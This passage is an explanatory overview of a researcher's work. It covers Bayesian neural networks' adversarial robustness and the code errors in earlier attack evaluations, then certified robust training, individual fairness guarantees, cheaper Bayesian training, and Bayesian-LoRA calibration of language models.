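Guessing at random would give 10%. The many-step attack therefore defeated every model, and the Bayesian ones did no better than the others.

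The networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal attacks either. For the second task, Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, discarded those with the most uncertain predictions, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over different discard rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% and a random one 50%. On MNIST, under an attack aimed at both the prediction and its uncertainty, the three methods that needed less computation than HMC scored between 18% and 27%, because they discarded clean images first. HMC scored 60% on MNIST but only 41% on FashionMNIST, so a more accurate posterior helped but did not make detection reliable.

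The third task mixed MNIST digits with FashionMNIST clothing, which a BNN trained on digits should flag as unfamiliar. Attacking only the clothing images made the model treat them as familiar and reject real digits. HMC's score fell from 84% to 47%. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, later developed general methods for manipulating a Bayesian model's uncertainty as well as its predictions.

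Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind four earlier papers that reported robust BNNs. Two are the 2020 paper and its longer version, both of which Patane co-wrote. The others are a 2018 paper by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal on detecting attacks and a 2021 paper by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues on a training method.

All the code they examined contained the same error. A network's last step, called softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities, and the attack code applied it a second time. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73. The repetition makes the probabilities more uniform and weakens the attack.

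The objection to the two papers by Patane's group has two further parts. The attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks, whereas a BNN averages their predictions. Feng and colleagues argued that an attack should use the loss of that average prediction, and that averaging the gradients usually produces a weaker attack. Some raw scores were also so large that the computer rounded the gradients to zero, which was a numerical fault rather than the cancellation in the theory.

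After they corrected these problems, accuracy on MNIST under the many-step attack was 2.2% with HMC, compared with 97% in the 2020 paper. With VI it was 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. The retest also allowed pixel changes three times as large, so the errors may not account for the whole difference. But Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes on their own networks and again found no significant difference between BNNs and ordinary networks.

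This conflicts with the longer paper, where HMC did far better than an ordinary network at the smaller limit. The code errors that Feng and colleagues reproduce come from the 2020 program. The longer paper links to a different program, so some of the errors may not apply to its results. But the formula in the longer paper still averages the gradients of separate networks, and the paper's main text does not discuss the criticisms.

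### Which parts of the argument survive

Feng and colleagues argued that the theory does not explain the robustness reported for real networks, though they did not contest it in the infinite limit. For numerical predictions, the longer paper's theorem covers the stronger attack they recommend, because it is about the gradient of the average output. If that gradient is zero, so is the gradient of any smooth loss computed from that output.

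The premises are much harder to defend for real networks. Images plausibly lie near a thin surface, but the proof needs that surface to be flat. It also needs zero loss everywhere on the surface, which networks with 95% accuracy have not reached. Exact posteriors cannot be computed in practice, and even HMC is too slow for most networks. Feng and colleagues used an HMC model with only about 100,000 parameters in their main tests and left open whether larger ones are robust.

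Even if all the premises held, a zero gradient would not rule out adversarial examples. For example, two networks might give the correct class the scores 2 + 3x₂ and 2 − 3x₂, which the logistic function converts to probabilities. At x₂ = 0 both probabilities are 88%, and the average gradient is zero. At x₂ = 1 they are 99% and 27%, so the average drops to 63%. The theorem applies only at points on the data surface, and an attacker who starts slightly off that surface would find a gradient to follow.

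Tests from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to rely on a BNN without a further defence. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua attacked a BNN trained with VI on MNIST, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. Training the same kind of network on a mixture of simulated attacks kept accuracy at 70% under the same attack. In the MNIST experiments in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a BNN under a one-step attack was more accurate than the other models when the changes to the images were small, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were larger.

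The prior also affects robustness. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), BNNs with a Gaussian prior, the kind the longer paper's proof assumes, were the least robust. That experiment attacked 100 sampled networks separately, so it is closer to a test of probabilistic robustness than of the averaged decision.

### Training for robustness

Patane and his colleagues had not relied on the Bayesian treatment alone. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states that BNNs trained with modern approximate methods "can be easily fooled by adversarial attacks", and that nobody can check the assumptions behind the theoretical guarantees in practice. Patane was joint first author with Wicker and Laurenti.

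Their method changes the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that scores how well a set of weights explains the data. The usual score is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y of a training image x. The robust likelihood mixes this with the lowest probability that the network gives to y for any input within a radius η of x:

robust likelihood = λ × p(y at x) + (1 − λ) × (lowest p(y) within η of x).

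In the main experiments λ was 0.25, so the worst case had three quarters of the weight in the robust likelihood. Suppose network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 at the image but only 0.15 at the worst nearby input, and network B gives it 0.85 and 0.65. The usual likelihood is higher for A, but the robust likelihood is 0.35 for A and 0.70 for B, so training shifts the posterior towards networks like B.

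Finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, so training uses a lower bound from bound propagation. After training, the same technique gives a certified accuracy, the share of test images that the BNN provably classifies correctly under any attack within the radius. This guarantee applies to a fixed set of networks drawn from the posterior. If new networks are drawn for each prediction, it holds only with a certain statistical confidence.

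The best certified accuracy was 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, both for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10 it was 50%, but for changes of at most 1/255, and accuracy without an attack was only about 60%. On MNIST, standard Bayesian training gave a certified accuracy of zero. So did training on simulated attacks, although those networks withstood about 80% of attacks. Training with the bound also made the BNNs more uncertain about unfamiliar images, as they should be.

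Feng and colleagues objected that the result only looks like Bayesian inference, because training with the changed objective no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Wicker and colleagues regarded the robust likelihood as a different but valid probability model. That is doubtful, because the worst case is computed separately for each possible label, so the resulting probabilities can add up to less than one. Generalised Bayesian inference, a broader framework, allows such scores in place of a likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses this framework to derive robust posteriors for linear models.

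Feng and colleagues found the same attack errors in the code for the 2021 paper. With the errors corrected, they put the accuracy of HMC under attack on FashionMNIST at about 6%, compared with 40% before. The errors do not affect the certified accuracies, which are computed by bound propagation without running an attack.

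## Trinity College Dublin: fairness, cheaper Bayesian training and calibrated language models

At Trinity, Patane works in the discipline of Software and Systems. His papers from 2025 and 2026 also list an affiliation with Lero, the Research Ireland Centre for Software. His staff page lists his current interests as fairness, privacy and interpretability, along with Bayesian methods that could make deep learning safer and more personalised in medicine. Two earlier papers with Kwiatkowska are relevant to privacy. One covers attacks on systems that identify people by their heartbeat, and the other covers how predictable such measurements are from one setting to another. Patane has no known public statements on wider AI risk or regulation.

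His most frequent recent co-authors are Moule Lin and Goetz Botterweck, both at Trinity, and Shuhao Guan at University College Dublin. Together they have mainly tried to reduce the computing resources that Bayesian training needs, testing their methods on photographs and language models. His work on fairness began earlier, at Oxford.

### Individual fairness

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. A man and a woman apply with the same income, savings and debts, and the network gives him 0.80 and her 0.62. Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar outputs, within a stated tolerance. To make this precise, one chooses a distance d between people, a threshold ε for counting as similar, and a tolerance δ. The network f is then individually fair if

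|f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for every pair x′, x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

If the distance ignores gender, the two applicants are at distance 0, and the network fails for any δ below 0.18. Group fairness, which is more widely used, compares statistics for whole groups. The bank could approve 60% of men and 60% of women and still treat these two people differently.

A proof of fairness is only as good as the distance it uses, which someone has to choose or learn from data. Deleting gender from the data is not enough, because occupation or working hours may reveal it. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations between features into account, so it can give less weight to differences that tend to go with gender.

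The definition resembles robustness, since both limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. But a robustness proof usually covers only the inputs close to one fixed input, such as a particular photograph. A fairness proof has to cover every pair of similar applicants, so approximations that are accurate only near one input are no use.

The last step of the network, which converts a raw score into a probability, also matters more. A higher score always gives a higher probability, so the scores alone are enough to check that a decision stays the same. But fairness concerns the size of the gap in probability, which the scores do not show directly. Raising a score from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 only moves it from 98.2% to 99.3%.

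### Proven and estimated fairness

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), Benussi, Patane and colleagues computed a proven upper limit on how much a network's output can differ between two similar people. They treated both people as unknowns and searched for the pair whose outputs differed most. The network's curved activation functions make this search hard, so they enclosed each curve between two chains of straight segments and used yes-or-no variables to record which segment applies. This turns the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard software can solve. With 32 points along each curve, the enclosure was accurate to about 0.00001.

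The solver uses branch and bound, as Patane's work on GPs did. The limit it finds may be higher than the true gap, partly because the method replaces the exact set of similar pairs with a larger one that is easier to describe. A low limit therefore proves that a network is fair, but a fair network may also get a high limit.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks that predicted income, missed payments, credit risk and violent crime. Some were trained without the sensitive features. For all of these, the limit on the gap between similar people's predictions was above 0.5 when people up to 0.25 apart counted as similar. A gap that large would put two similar people on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off.

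The team also trained networks to be fairer. For each person x in the training data, the solver finds the similar person x* whose output differs most. Training then minimises

λ × (prediction error at x) + (1 − λ) × |f(x) − f(x*)|.

λ was set to 1, which gives ordinary training, for the first half of training and to 0.5 for the second half. The robust likelihood of 2021 similarly mixes the usual score with a worst case.

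For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified gap was on average 78,598 times smaller than with the sensitive features removed. It was 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR, a fair training method that searches for unfair pairs using gradients. Factors this large are possible only if some gaps are almost zero, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, rose slightly, so the networks still distinguished the classes, though perhaps by very small differences in probability. The definition allows two people with probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 to get different decisions. Training took about three hours on average, for networks with at most two hidden layers of 64 neurons. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) is a later paper on training networks with certified individual fairness.

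At Trinity, Patane turned to the fairness of BNNs with Alice Doherty, also of Trinity, and his earlier co-authors Wicker and Laurenti. In *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Doherty, Wicker and colleagues, 2023), they estimated fairness instead of proving it. They picked people at random and adapted two standard attacks to look for a similar person with a very different prediction. An attack can miss the worst case, so this method may underestimate the largest difference in predictions, whereas the 2022 limits may overestimate it.

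On two datasets, with gender as the sensitive feature, BNNs trained with HMC had smaller gaps than ordinary networks in nearly all comparisons. BNNs trained with VI usually did too, except on one dataset with the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging 50 networks from an HMC posterior halved the gap compared with using one. But even one network from the posterior was fairer than an average of separately trained ordinary networks, so averaging cannot fully explain the difference.

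The attack on the BNNs averages the gradients of the separate networks, the step that Feng and colleagues later criticised, so part of the improvement from 1 network to 50 could be due to a weaker attack. This objection does not apply to the single-network result, which involves no averaging.

In both fairness papers, deeper networks tended to be fairer, although they are usually easier to attack. Patane and his co-authors suggested that a deeper network depends less on any single feature and more on combinations of features, but they did not test this explanation.

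### Finite networks as mixtures of Gaussian processes

Patane's first GP paper at Oxford analysed neural networks as if they were infinitely wide, but gave no way to compute the error this introduces for real ones. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) bounds that error by using a mixture of GPs instead of a single one. The method also works for trained networks, whose weights no longer share a distribution.

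The method goes through the network one layer at a time and replaces the distribution of each layer's values with a finite set of points. Suppose it replaces a neuron's value with 1 and 2, each with probability one half, and the next weight has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. Multiplying the two gives an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, and the other with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Using more points makes the approximation more accurate but adds more components to the mixture.

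Adams and colleagues measured the error with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most 0.1 for a single output, the distributions' means differ by at most 0.1, as do their standard deviations. The team proved that the error can be made as small as desired at any finite set of inputs. In the experiments, fairly small mixtures were usually accurate enough, but deeper networks required more computation.

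The result helps with choosing a prior, though it does not certify a whole region of inputs. It is hard to tell what a distribution over thousands of weights implies about a network's predictions, but a GP lets researchers specify directly that a function should be smooth or periodic. Adams and colleagues adjusted the network's prior to reduce the error bound between the network and a chosen GP. After training on data, the resulting BNNs did better than BNNs whose priors were chosen by existing methods.

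### Why Bayesian training is expensive

VI usually gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation, so a BNN stores twice as many numbers as an ordinary network. Each prediction also takes many passes through the network. Very deep networks are difficult to train this way.

One remedy is to let many weights share the same distribution. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Weight Sharing for Bayesian Neural Networks*, plotted each weight by its mean and standard deviation, grouped nearby points into clusters, and merged very similar clusters. A weight near the middle of a cluster uses that cluster's distribution, and one near the edge uses a blend of several. Weights with large means or unusually large gradients keep their own distributions, because they probably affect the output most.

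This reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 50 and the size of the model by 75%. The size shrank less, presumably because the model still has to store which cluster each weight belongs to. The team could train large image networks such as ResNet-101 and a Vision Transformer with a small loss of accuracy.

Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, controlled the weights of a layer through a much smaller random matrix U. In the simplest form, the average weight matrix for a given U is

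W = T₁ U T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are learned matrices that expand U to full size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If U is 30 × 30, it has 900 entries, and T₁ and T₂ have 30,000 each. To give U a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian, the team used a normalising flow, a learned, reversible transformation that bends a simple distribution into a more complicated one. They reported about 51% fewer parameters and models about 75% smaller, with accuracy and uncertainty estimates that matched the best existing methods. The saving in storage comes at the price of more computation for each prediction.

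The same method can flag unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much of the network's internal signal lies outside the directions that U covers. Lin and colleagues proved that every unfamiliar input scores higher than every familiar one if a quantity S is more than twice the approximation error. In their measurements S was about 0.15 and the error about 0.03, so the condition held. But they acknowledged that they could not prove this in advance, because nobody knows during training what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The condition can only be checked by experiment.

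### Bayesian-LoRA

Large language models have billions of weights, so even doubling the number of parameters is a serious burden. The models also tend to become overconfident after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by applying the small-matrix idea to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method of fine-tuning. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

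LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A.

Here B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, r is their shared inner dimension, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 9, B and A together have 73,728, and training changes only these.

Ordinary LoRA finds one value for each entry of B and A. Bayesian-LoRA makes both matrices random, giving each its own small matrix U, which was 9 × 9 in the main experiments. One sample of the model takes four steps:

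1. Draw random numbers from a Gaussian with learned means and variances, once for A and once for B.
2. Pass them through a normalising flow to get the two small matrices.
3. Expand these to the size of A and B, and add some noise.
4. Multiply B by A and add the result to the original weights.

Each repetition gives a slightly different language model. Suppose four samples give an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55. The average is 0.75, and the spread shows that the answer is uncertain given the fine-tuning data. On an easier question, the samples might give 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, and the average would be 0.95. A single LoRA model could give 0.95 for both questions.

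Training maximises

(average fit to the data) − KL(q(U) ‖ p(U)) − (D/2)(λ² − 1 − 2 ln λ).

The second term measures how far the learned distribution of the small matrices, q(U), has moved from their prior, p(U), summed over all of them. In the third term, D is the number of entries in all the A and B matrices, and λ sets the amount of noise in step 3. The penalty per entry is zero at λ = 1, about 1.8 at λ = 0.1, and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Training therefore makes the model more certain only if the fit to the data improves enough to outweigh the penalty.

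With no randomness, the method reduces to an ordinary LoRA update. Lin and colleagues checked this on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. With no flow and almost no randomness, accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary LoRA, and calibration was about the same. The full method reached 81.6% and was better calibrated.

### Calibration and where the headline figures come from

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. If it gives another 100 with 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap for those is zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers, so here it is 10 points. Lin and colleagues computed it by sorting answers into 15 ranges of confidence. A model can have a low ECE without being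 accurate, since one that guesses between two options and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

They also used negative log-likelihood, which is −ln p when the model assigns probability p to the correct option. It is 0.11 at p = 0.9 but 4.6 at p = 0.01, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The paper's headline figures are reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in negative log-likelihood compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On WinoGrande-S, a commonsense test with a small training set, ECE fell from 30.8 to 4.9. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the negative log-likelihood of a model with 14 billion parameters fell from 2.165 to 0.513. Compared with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights after training, both reductions are about 37%.

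These are the ECE results on all six reasoning tests, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande-M | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
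| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

BLoB is an earlier method that learns a distribution over LoRA weights during training. Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, divides a trained model's raw scores by one number chosen on a separate set of examples. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 99%, dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 91%.

Bayesian-LoRA had the best ECE on two of the six tests, and its lead over BLoB on WinoGrande-M was only 0.01. It had the best accuracy on five. Training took only 23% longer than with ordinary LoRA and used almost no extra memory. Prediction is slower, because the four samples used for these results take about 2.8 times as long as a single pass.

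Bayesian-LoRA did best relative to the other methods when the test questions differed from the training questions. Lin and colleagues trained a model on OpenBookQA and tested it on four university subjects. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE in computer science, law and health, with 16.5 in law compared with 23.9 for Laplace. Laplace did better in engineering, with 12.8 compared with 20.4 for Bayesian-LoRA. All these errors are far above the 5.7 that Bayesian-LoRA scored on OpenBookQA. Calibration is measured as an average over a particular test set, so a good score guarantees nothing about other questions or any single answer. The Oxford certificates, by contrast, cover every input in a stated set, but only for much smaller networks.

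*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the American research institute SRI International, casts some doubt on how useful such methods are in general. It compared BLoB, Laplace and other Bayesian versions of LoRA on newer models, but did not test Bayesian-LoRA. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling did about as well as the more complicated methods. Several of the usual tests also left little for fine-tuning to improve. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

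The Bayesian methods helped most when there was little training data, and their advantage disappeared as the training set grew. This fits the large improvement Lin and colleagues found on WinoGrande-S. For people who only need a well-calibrated classifier, Samplawski and colleagues recommended collecting some extra examples and using temperature scaling. They saw more promise in using Bayesian uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. When they added heavy noise to radiology images, ordinary fine-tuned models stayed confident in their wrong answers. Most of the Bayesian models became more uncertain, as they should, but temperature scaling was again competitive.
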